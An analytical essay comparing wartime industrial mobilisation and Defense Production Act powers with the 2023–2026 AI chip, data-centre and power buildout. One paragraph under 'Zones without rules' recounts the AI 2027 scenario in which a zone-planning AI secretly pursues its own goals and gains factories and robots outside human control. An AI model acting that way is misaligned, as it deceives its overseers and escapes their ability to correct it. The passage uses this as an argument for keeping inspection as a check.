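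Historians disagree about who controlled wartime mobilisation. Paul Koistinen, in *Arsenal of World War II* (2004), describes the armed services and large corporations as dominating it, with company executives running many of the civilian agencies. Mark Wilson thinks business and government were "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter partners". Duncan (2017), reviewing Wilson's *Destructive Creation*, finds that Wilson's evidence doesn't settle the question. The government cancelled contracts and changed specifications. It also seized plants, sometimes to break strikes and sometimes because employers would not honour union membership rules. But General Motors and Du Pont found large tax loopholes, and big firms won most of the main contracts.

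The timing suggests that payment was the main cause of the early growth. Military aircraft output grew 3.17-fold in 1941, before both War Powers Acts and the car ban. The government already had some power to give its orders priority, and the industry was small and could draw on idle workers, so the 1941 growth does not isolate the effect of payment. But it does show that a very fast ramp can begin while most civilian industry carries on as usual. Compulsion mattered more from 1942, when war production had grown so large that it could expand only by taking metal and factories from other uses.

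A robot industry would probably go through the same two stages. Building ten million humanoids a year would take fewer workers than building wartime aircraft did, so robot makers could reach that output by paying for what they need. An industry large enough to need half the country's aluminium would have to outbid other buyers or get the government to ration it.

### The Soviet case

Soviet managers had far harsher powers. From June 1940, quitting a job without permission was a crime, and from December 1941, workers who left defence plants faced five to eight years in a labour camp. Mark Harrison estimates in *Accounting for War* (1996) that defence took about 60 per cent of Soviet output in 1943, up from 17 per cent in 1940. The US share peaked at about 40 per cent.

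Soviet weapons output nevertheless grew more slowly than American output. Soviet aircraft production rose about fourfold between 1940 and 1944, from about 10,600 to 40,000, while American production rose 16-fold. In Denain and Rivière's data, Soviet tank output grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, compared with 4.5 for American tanks. The comparison is unfair to the Soviet Union, which was already making many weapons before the war, lost territory that had held about 40 per cent of its population, and had to move more than 1,500 factories east. Coercion may have prevented a collapse, but there is no sign that it produced a faster ramp than American contracts did.

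Soviet coercion also did terrible harm. Courts convicted millions of people for lateness, absence or leaving their jobs. Wendy Goldman and Donald Filtzer describe in *Fortress Dark and Stern* (2021) how workers in industrial towns far from the front starved, because the state had too little food for everyone and fed the army first.

States used much of this coercion to keep exhausted people at work, which would be pointless with robots. A state that wanted automated industry to grow faster would use force mainly to take land and materials and to hold down consumption.

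### What the Defense Production Act still allows

Congress modelled the Defense Production Act of 1950 on the War Powers Acts, but let four of its seven parts lapse in 1953. The table compares the wartime powers with the law as of early December 2026.

| Wartime power | Position today |
|---|---|
| Putting government orders first | In force, and in regular use |
| Compulsory contracts | In force, though companies can normally refuse orders for things they don't supply |
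| Allocating materials and facilities | In force, but barely used since the Korean War |
| Paying for new capacity | In force, with little money |
| Requisitioning property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| Price and wage ceilings | Lapsed in 1953 |
| Settling labour disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |

The legal basis for something like the car ban therefore still exists, because the wartime limitation orders also relied on a power to allocate materials. To use that power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president would have to find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would further limit the priority powers to declared emergencies, natural disasters and public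 health crises.

Even the existing powers are temporary. They lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and a stopgap law has extended most of them only to 11 December 2026 (text in Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026).

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic unless it dropped its contractual bans on using its AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thinks neither side had a certain legal case. The government's right to move to the front of the queue for an existing product is well established. Demanding the product without its restrictions is harder to justify, and ordering Anthropic to retrain the model is harder still, because that looks like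 demanding something the company doesn't make. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk instead, according to *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026), an independent compilation of legal research.

Rozenshtein points out that the government can change what a company does without going to court, if its threat is credible enough. Similarly, a company that signed a profitable contract in 1942 knew the government could have ordered it to sign, so the small number of compulsory orders understates how much compulsion mattered.

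In *AI 2027*, the White House plans to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from weaker AI companies and give them to the leading one, raising its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. The act's power to requisition property lapsed long ago, so the government would have to argue that the power to allocate "facilities" covers the transfer. Courts might reject that argument, but they might rule too late to matter.

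### Energy and minerals

So far the government has used the Defense Production Act on energy and minerals mainly to offer money. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* lists 2025 orders that extended the act's loans to mineral production and required agencies to consider using it for shipyards and seabed minerals. In July 2025 the Pentagon also bought $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years.

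Power equipment followed in April 2026, when the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) declared transformers, transmission lines, circuit breakers and the steel used in them essential to national defence. It also waived the usual spending limits, including the requirement for an act of Congress for larger projects. The law firm Foley & Lardner advised clients that this and the other April determinations don't directly require companies to do anything.

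The available money is tiny by wartime standards. Congress provided $1 billion in 2025, about 0.003 per cent of GDP. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports awards of $42 million for a gas pipeline, up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, $425 million for 13 coal plants and $75 million for a coal export terminal. None of these awards pays for a transformer factory. The Pentagon has asked for $30.4 billion for 2027, which would still be only about 0.1 per cent of GDP.

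An executive order in March gave the Energy Department the power to direct contracts as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* explains that the government can make manufacturers serve domestic customers before foreign ones. That would help an American data centre get its transformer sooner. But a factory that makes 100 transformers a year and has orders for 300 would still leave 200 orders unfilled that year, whichever customers it served first.

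### Permits, grids and neighbours

Wartime builders seldom waited for permission. Early in 1943 the government told about 1,500 people around Hanford, Washington, to leave their homes so that it could make plutonium there. Construction of the first large reactor began that summer, and the reactor was running by September 1944. The site became one of the most contaminated places in the country, and cleaning it up will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

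Large projects now take much longer to start:

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Federal environmental impact statement, completed 2010–18 | 3.5 years (median) |
| New power plant, from grid application to operation, completed 2023 | about 5 years |
| Grid connection for a data centre above 100 megawatts, northern Virginia | up to 7 years |
| SunZia power line, New Mexico to Arizona, from proposal to construction | about 17 years |

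The first figure comes from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, the second from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and the third from the utility Dominion Energy in 2024. The grid figures include time to build lines and substations, so abolishing every rule would not reduce them to zero.

The federal government has tried to shorten environmental reviews. A 2023 law set a two-year limit for environmental impact statements, and since July 2025 developers have been able to pay 125 per cent of a review's cost to have it finished within a year. An executive order the same month directed agencies to find exemptions for large data centres and the power equipment that serves them, and to offer federal land. The effect of these measures is limited because many data centres are on private land and need no full federal review.

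State regulators and utilities control much of the rest. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked federal regulators to write national rules for connecting large users to the transmission grid, with quicker studies for users willing to cut demand when power is short. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets its grid operator disconnect large new users in an emergency. Under such rules, users get connected sooner but accept less reliable power, which suits a data centre that can pause its work better than it suits an aluminium smelter.

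Local opposition can stop a project. According to Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, opponents helped block $18 billion of American data-centre projects and delay another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, though some of the blocked developers may have built elsewhere. In August 2025, Tucson's council unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents objected to its use of water and power. A robot factory would also bring noise, lorries and demand for electricity, and if it employed hardly anyone, it would offer neighbours little besides tax revenue.

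### How much time would waiving the rules save?

The example below is a large automated factory on a new site. The durations are illustrative, and each range gives the months in which a step starts and ends.

| Step | Present rules | No legal waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Choose site and design factory | 0–6 | 0–6 |
| Wait for building and environmental permits | 6–30 | none |
| Build factory | 30–48 | 6–24 |
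| Wait for grid studies and approval | 6–36 | none |
| Build substation and power line | 36–60 | 6–30 |
| Install and test machines | 60–66 | 30–36 |

Removing all the legal waiting saves 30 of the 66 months. Waiving only the factory's permits saves nothing, because the building would be ready at month 24 but have no power until month 60. Waiving only the grid approvals saves 12 months. Partial reforms can therefore save little or no time, even when each one works as intended.

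If every project doubled a company's capacity and each began only after the last had finished, the annual multiplier would rise from 1.13 to 1.26. That is a large improvement, but still far below the growth rate of wartime aircraft production. To approach that rate, the company would also have to build faster and overlap its projects.

Waiting for approval slows growth less than a construction delay of the same length, because an application ties up hardly any steel or machinery. A company that knows what it will need can apply early. But when industry is growing fast, it has to apply for far more capacity than it has now. With a 30-month wait and an economy that doubles every 20 years, planners need permission today to expand capacity by 9 per cent. If the economy doubles every year, they need permission to expand it to 5.7 times its current level, which few councils or utilities would approve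 based on a forecast.

AI could write the applications and help officials review them. It could also help opponents, who may not now have the money for a long lawsuit.

### Zones without rules

The special economic zones in *AI 2027* would avoid these delays by waiving most regulations within them. China's experience suggests that zones can help. In *The Economic Impact of Special Economic Zones* (2013), Jin Wang found that zones raised foreign investment per head in Chinese municipalities by about 22 per cent and productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points a year. These gains are useful but far smaller than an industrial explosion. Shenzhen, the most famous zone, grew much faster, but it had Hong Kong next door and millions of migrants from the rest of China.

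A zone's factories still need copper from mines and electricity from power stations that may lie outside it, where the ordinary rules apply. Pollution also leaves the zone, as contamination from Hanford did when it reached the Columbia River. In the United States, a president could open federal land, but only Congress could exempt a zone from laws such as the Clean Air Act.

Safety rules might also be worth keeping as a check on the AI that plans the zones. In the version of *AI 2027* in which the race continues, that AI secretly works towards its own goals, and the zones give it factories and robots that nobody else controls. Inspectors who could stop work would slow construction, but they might notice that something was wrong.

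### Building somewhere else

Companies could also move to countries that approve projects quickly. As a rough comparison, Tesla acquired land in Shanghai in October 2018 and delivered the first cars built there to customers about 14 months later. In Germany the equivalent wait was about 26 months, from January 2020 to March 2022. The pandemic and changes to Tesla's plans explain part of the difference. German officials also let Tesla build under provisional permits, at its own risk, and granted final approval less than three weeks before the first deliveries. Other governments could copy that arrangement without abolishing any environmental standard.

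The objection to building abroad is that the host government gains control over the factory. A government that can approve a plant in weeks can seize it just as quickly, and would be more tempted to as automated industry became more valuable. The company's home government may also object. The United States already controls exports of advanced AI chips, so American companies that build large AI data centres in the Gulf depend on both governments. Moving abroad also does little to speed industrial growth worldwide if every new site orders transformers and machine tools from the same few makers.

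### Would authoritarian states have an advantage?

Besides holding down consumption more easily, authoritarian states might coordinate better. A comment on Forethought's podcast suggests that large-scale coordination could outweigh an early lead in AI if deployment lags behind infrastructure. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China puts its leading AI company in a development zone at the world's largest nuclear power plant and sends more than 80 per cent of new chips there. An American president would need the largely untested allocation power to do the same.

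But a government that nobody can refuse may not learn that its plan is failing. In 1958 Chinese leaders set out to double steel output in a year. Officials reported success, but about 3 million of the 11 million tonnes came from small local furnaces and was mostly useless. The campaign took farmers away from the harvest, and the famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. Sensors and honest AI systems would make reports harder to falsify, but they would not help if the leaders had chosen the wrong target and nobody dared to tell them.

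The advantage may also be temporary, because democracies can change their laws quickly in a crisis. Congress passed the First War Powers Act 11 days after Pearl Harbor and the Defense Production Act 11 weeks after the Korean War began, both in less time than it takes to build a large factory.

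## What does the data-centre and power buildout since 2023 show?

Since 2023, technology companies have been building AI data centres about as fast as money allows. As in a wartime ramp, they feared losing to their rivals and could sell nearly everything they built. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply. But no government held back other industries to make room for the buildout. People put up the buildings, and AI contributed mostly software.

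The buildout can test how fast industry grows when money is plentiful and competition is strong, but the government isn't using wartime powers. It is a better test because demand exceeded supply, so growth depended on how much suppliers could make. It also indicates how quickly human crews can build for a customer who will pay heavily to save a month. It can't test robot labour, and it is a weak test of AI planning because human managers ran the projects.

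| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Latest multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power sold (million H100 equivalents) | 1.3 (Nvidia and Google only) | 5.3 | about 14 | | 2.5 |
| TSMC's advanced chip packaging (wafers a month, year end) | 15,000 | 35,000 | 75,000 | | 2.1 |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | $150 billion | $250 billion | $410 billion | $730 billion (plans) | 1.8 |
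| Electricity used by data centres worldwide (terawatt-hours) | | 415 | 485 | | 1.17 |
| New American power plants and batteries (gigawatts) | | 49 | 53 | 86 (plans) | 1.09 |

The packaging figures are rounded estimates from analysts. The spending figures for 2023 to 2025 are rounded from company reports and include leased equipment. The plant figures come from the US Energy Information Administration.

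### Better chips or more chips?

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

By this measure, chip output grew as fast as the best wartime ramps. Sales by Nvidia and Google, the only two makers with data for 2023, grew 3.1-fold in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that sales grew 2.7-fold in 2025 when Amazon, AMD and Huawei are included. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put the trend since 2024 at 2.5-fold a year, a doubling every nine months. Sales grew even faster during 2023, roughly sixfold, largely because they started from a small base of under 100,000 H100 equivalents sold by Nvidia and Google in the last quarter of 2022.

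Much of the later growth came from better chips. The table compares Nvidia's sales in the first nine months of 2024 and 2025, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates.

| Nvidia's AI chips | January–September 2024 | January–September 2025 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2.6 million | 3.3 million | 1.25 |
| Value, at a fixed price for each type | $57 billion | $104 billion | 1.8 |
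| Maximum power draw | 1.6 gigawatts | 3.3 gigawatts | 2.0 |
| Computing power (H100 equivalents) | 2.1 million | 6.0 million | 2.9 |

The number of chips understates growth in production, because Nvidia's newer chips contain two large pieces of silicon where the H100 has one. Total computing power overstates it, since some of the increase comes from better chip design rather than from the factory. The fairest measure is value at fixed prices. Wartime statisticians had the same difficulty with trainers and bombers, and the War Production Board used a similar method for aircraft.

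Computing power was growing much faster than investment in chips long before the AI boom. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says that investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. That works out at about 7 per cent a year for investment and 41 per cent for computing power. A forecaster who uses the growth of computing power to predict the growth of robot output assumes that robots will improve as quickly as chips.

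The year before was closer to a pure production ramp. From 2023 to 2024, the number, value and power draw of Nvidia's chips all roughly tripled, because Nvidia was mostly selling more H100s and close variants. Over the two years, the value of its output grew about 2.3-fold a year. American military aircraft output, valued at fixed costs, grew 2.1-fold a year between 1941 and 1944. But aircraft already accounted for more than 1 per cent of American GDP in 1941, while Nvidia's 2023 chips were worth about $29 billion, or 0.1 per cent.

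Chip makers also had capacity to convert, because the factories that make silicon for AI chips make similar silicon for phones and laptops. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the stacked memory itself, not silicon for the processors. The chipmaker TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in each of 2024 and 2025, so even a bottleneck grew about as fast as wartime aircraft production. Conversion will help less once AI takes most of the world's advanced silicon, because further growth will then depend on new chip factories.

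Huawei is a rough test of whether state support speeds up a production ramp. The Chinese government backs it, and American export controls keep out much of its competition. Its output of computing power rose 2.9-fold between the same two nine-month periods, which matched Nvidia's growth, though Huawei started from a base about a fifteenth the size of Nvidia's. This is only weak evidence that state support made little difference, because Epoch AI's figures for Huawei are imprecise and export controls also restrict the equipment Huawei's suppliers can buy.

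### From chips to electricity

Dollar spending has grown more slowly than computing power. Capital spending by the four companies rose by a factor of about 1.7 a year from 2023 to 2026, doubling every 16 months. That is close to the recent growth rate of Chinese electric-vehicle production. Some of the increase reflects higher prices for scarce parts. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* gives similar figures for a slightly different group of five companies, with spending above $400 billion in 2025 and a further 75 per cent rise expected in 2026.

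Electricity use grew far more slowly. The IEA found that data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Enlit World reports that AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more.

That 50 per cent is hard to reconcile with the chip figures, which imply that the combined power draw of all AI chips in use more than doubled in 2025. Delay probably explains part of the gap. Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Many AI chips also run in ordinary data centres, and few run at full power all day.

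The IEA expects slower growth than the chip makers' record would suggest. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the agency projects data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Their use would double in about five years, roughly as fast as the whole American economy grew during the war. The agency says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely in the near term, though relieving them could lead to higher demand after 2030.

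### The fastest builds

The best-known fast build is Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, the first large data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, xAI filled a disused Electrolux appliance factory with 100,000 H100 chips in 122 days and had it online in July 2024. Epoch AI dates the start slightly later, with 25,000 chips running on 11 August and 100,000 by 2 September.

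CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* says those 122 days produced a 300-megawatt facility, which is about twice the true figure. Colossus 1's first 100,000 chips would have used about 140 megawatts. The site reached 278 megawatts in February 2025, after xAI had doubled the number of chips.

Colossus 2, a few miles away, is a better guide to large projects.

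| Project | Milestone | Time since work began | Computing equipment's power | What speeded it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | First 100,000 chips | 122 days, by xAI's count | about 140 megawatts | Disused factory, gas turbines on site |
| Colossus 2 | First chips running, October 2025 | under 8 months | 239 megawatts | Existing warehouse, rented gas turbines |
| Colossus 2 | June 2026 | 15.5 months | 946 megawatts | The same, plus new buildings |
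| OpenAI's Stargate site, Abilene, Texas | November 2026 | about 2.5 years | 824 megawatts | Gas turbines on site, alongside the grid |

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates these milestones from satellite images and SpaceX's share-offering documents. xAI put the turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Meta saved time in Ohio by housing chips in large tents, as Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* describes.

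These dates are approximate. Satellite images show when a roof is finished but not when the chips inside start running, so Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the building takes 150 days, or longer if the cooling or power equipment isn't there yet. Its power estimates based on cooling equipment can be off by a factor of two, although company documents support the Colossus 2 figures.

xAI's Colossus 2 data centre took about as long to build as the first large wartime reactor at Hanford. This is good evidence that a private company can match wartime construction times on a single project. It is weaker evidence that a whole industry could, because xAI took shortcuts that few companies could take at once. Solaris, which rented turbines to xAI, had orders for 1,700 megawatts in 2025, and SemiAnalysis calculates that 67 per cent of that capacity was for xAI. A second company trying to build as quickly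 would have found few turbines left to rent.

More typical large projects take longer. The sites that Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025 took, or were projected to take, 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of total power. Binder's main growth estimate assumes that a building takes about a year to put up, at the fast end of that range.

### A long queue is not a long build time

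Power equipment is the slowest part of the buildout. Neon Vagabond's article puts the backlog for gas turbines into the early 2030s and the time to build a transmission line at about a decade. It is tempting to read a five-year wait for a turbine as evidence that turbines take five years to make, but most of that time is a queue:

waiting time = orders ahead of you ÷ yearly output

At the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts. It was aiming to produce 20 gigawatts a year by the middle of 2026:

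80 ÷ 20 = 4 years

If GE Vernova doubled its output, the wait would fall to two years, even though each turbine would take just as long to make. Binder therefore leaves queues out of his growth rates and counts only the time needed to make and install equipment.

Transformers show the difference more clearly because buyers used to get them quickly. The US Department of Energy found that large transformers from American factories took 5 to 12 months to arrive in 2010, including design and materials. By 2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at about 128 weeks, or 29 months. Transformers have not become much harder to make since 2010, so at least 17 months of that wait is probably queueing.

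Leaving queues out is right for calculating how fast an economy could grow if it planned years ahead, but too optimistic for predicting the first few years, because a company that wants turbines today has to join the queue or wait for new factories. New factories also take years to open. Hitachi Energy announced a large transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028.

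### Why didn't turbine makers expand sooner?

Gas-turbine makers had expanded for earlier booms and lost money. American developers added a record 58 gigawatts of power plants in 2002, nearly all gas-fired, and then turbine orders collapsed. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the world's factories could make about 400 large gas turbines a year, while buyers wanted about 110. That year Siemens and General Electric together announced nearly 19,000 job cuts, mostly in their power businesses.

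Suppose a new turbine factory costs $1 billion and earns $200 million a year while demand lasts. It pays for itself only if the boom continues for five years after it opens. A manufacturer that already has four years of orders can raise its prices instead, without risking an empty factory. GE Vernova plans to go from 20 gigawatts a year in 2026 to 24 in 2028, a rise of about 10 per cent a year. But its competitor Mitsubishi Heavy Industries said in 2025 that it would double its capacity within two years.

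American machine-tool makers were just as wary in 1940, because the Depression had nearly ruined them. The Defense Plant Corporation reassured them by ordering tools before anyone had decided which factories would use them. Sales rose from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942, multiplying by 1.9 each year on average, although some of that increase was inflation. Machine tools are a fair comparison with turbines because both are heavy, precise and slow to make.

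The slow growth of turbine output is therefore stronger evidence of weak incentives than of physical limits. A technology company could do what the Defense Plant Corporation did by paying for a turbine factory or guaranteeing years of orders. The evidence isn't conclusive, because turbine blades have to survive extreme heat and only a few foundries can cast them. If manufacturers with guaranteed orders still increased output by only 10 per cent a year, the case for a physical limit would be much stronger.

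A counter-argument is that other suppliers will respond once prices rise far enough. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* warns against underestimating how much the supply of most data-centre components can expand. xAI's rented turbines and the batteries it installed at Colossus 2 support this view. But these substitutes usually cost more and come from smaller industries that would soon have queues too.

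### Announced and delivered capacity

Counting announcements would make the buildout look much faster than it was.

| Announcement | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nearly 600 data-centre projects, over 30 gigawatts in total, would open in 2026 | About 200 projects and 10 gigawatts were likely to open |
| xAI would take Colossus 2 to one gigawatt in 12 months | It took about 15.5 months |
| Musk said in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt | About 239 megawatts was running at the time |
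| OpenAI's Stargate project would exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029 | 0.6 gigawatts was running in April 2026 |
| OpenAI would expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts | OpenAI withdrew, and Microsoft took 900 megawatts next door |

The first row comes from SynMax, which sells satellite-based construction forecasts. It expected only about a third of the announced capacity to be likely to arrive on time. By comparison, industry delivered nearly three-quarters of what the armed services requested for 1942, even though those requests were inflated. Data-centre announcements are less reliable because they cost little to make. Developers may apply to several utilities for the same project and build wherever they get power first.

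Epoch AI quickly pointed out that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, as 3DTested reported, too little for the number of chips Musk had described. Bisnow had made a smaller error in 2025, when it reported that 200 megawatts was running six months after xAI bought the warehouse. Satellite images from that September show enough cooling for 200 megawatts, but several of the turbines were not fully connected.

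Stargate's delivery record is not as bad as the table suggests. Construction at most of its seven American sites began only in the second half of 2025 or later, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found work under way at all of them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists 824 megawatts of computing equipment at Abilene in November. With cooling and other loads, that implies about 1.2 gigawatts, which is all OpenAI now plans there. But to reach 9 gigawatts by the end of 2028, Stargate's capacity would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year from its April level, as fast as the best wartime ramps.

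### Workers, neighbours and lenders

Worker shortages have not stopped the buildout so far. More than 5,000 people work on the Abilene site. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay scales this up to 417,000 workers for 100 gigawatts and suggests labour may become the worst shortage. That total assumes all 100 gigawatts are under construction at once. If each site takes two and a half years to build, a country adding 10 gigawatts a year needs about 100,000 site workers at any time, compared with 8 million in American construction.

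The true number is higher because data centres also need power plants and lines. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs estimates construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. That is 4 per cent of construction workers, but electricians are scarcer, and the country has only about 800,000 of them. American shipyards added about 1.5 million workers in three and a half years during the war. The data-centre boom has added far fewer, partly because much of the spending goes on chips made in Asia.

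Local resistance has grown along with the sites. Lordstown, Ohio, where Stargate has a project, has banned future data centres, and residents have opposed the Michigan site. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* described data centres as a major issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. Shortages of grid capacity have also led to refusals, as when the utility AEP Ohio paused new data-centre connections.

Financing had not yet limited the buildout when AI shares fell that autumn. In August, Epoch AI concluded in an analysis of Anthropic's plans, listed in its *AI data centers*, that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to adding computing power. But the analysis predates the fall in shares, and a large company with fast-growing revenue can borrow more easily than a small turbine supplier.

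### Which wartime rates did the buildout match?

| Since 2023 | Annual multiplier | Wartime America | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips, value at fixed prices, 2023–25 | 2.3 | Military aircraft, value at fixed costs, 1941–44 | 2.1 |
| Nvidia's chips, maximum power draw, 2023–25 | 2.5 | Airframe weight, 1940–44 | 2.6 |
| Largest data centre, power, August 2024 to November 2026 | 1.9 | No close equivalent | |
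| GE Vernova's gas turbines, planned, 2026–28 | 1.1 | Machine tools, 1939–42 | 1.9 |
| American electricity generation, 2024–25 | 1.03 | Electricity generated by American utilities, 1939–44 | 1.12 |

AI chip production grew as fast as wartime aircraft production, though for only two years and from a smaller share of the economy. Production of power equipment and electricity grew far more slowly than it did during the war. Wartime utilities had the advantage of spare capacity left over from the Depression, which they could use without building new plants.

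Chip makers grew as fast as wartime industry with money alone, which weakens the argument that wartime ramps set a ceiling because they had both money and authority behind them. But no measure of physical output clearly beat the wartime record, so the buildout does not show industry breaking the supposed ceiling. Only computing power in 2023 grew faster than production did in the best wartime years, and it started from a tiny base.

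The claim that historical ramps are a floor for AI-directed growth holds up for chips and fails for power. Its supporters could reply that human managers ran this buildout, and that an AI planner would have ordered the turbine factories in 2023. That is plausible, because the shortage was predictable and the obstacle was mainly financial risk. But the planner would still have needed someone to pay for factories that might end up idle.

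If chip output keeps growing at its recent pace, new chips will soon need more power than the slower-growing supply can provide. The AI chips sold in the first nine months of 2025 draw up to 5.5 gigawatts, and data centres need roughly twice their chips' rated power, so a full year of sales at that rate would need about 15 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, so the American share would be about 11 gigawatts. If the power draw of new chips doubled every year, those sold in 2028 would need nearly 90 gigawatts in the United States alone. In 2025 American developers added 53 gigawatts of power plants and batteries for all purposes, mostly solar panels, which produce nothing at night, and batteries, which only store electricity. Either output of power equipment will have to grow several times faster than its makers now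 plan, or growth in chip output will have to slow.
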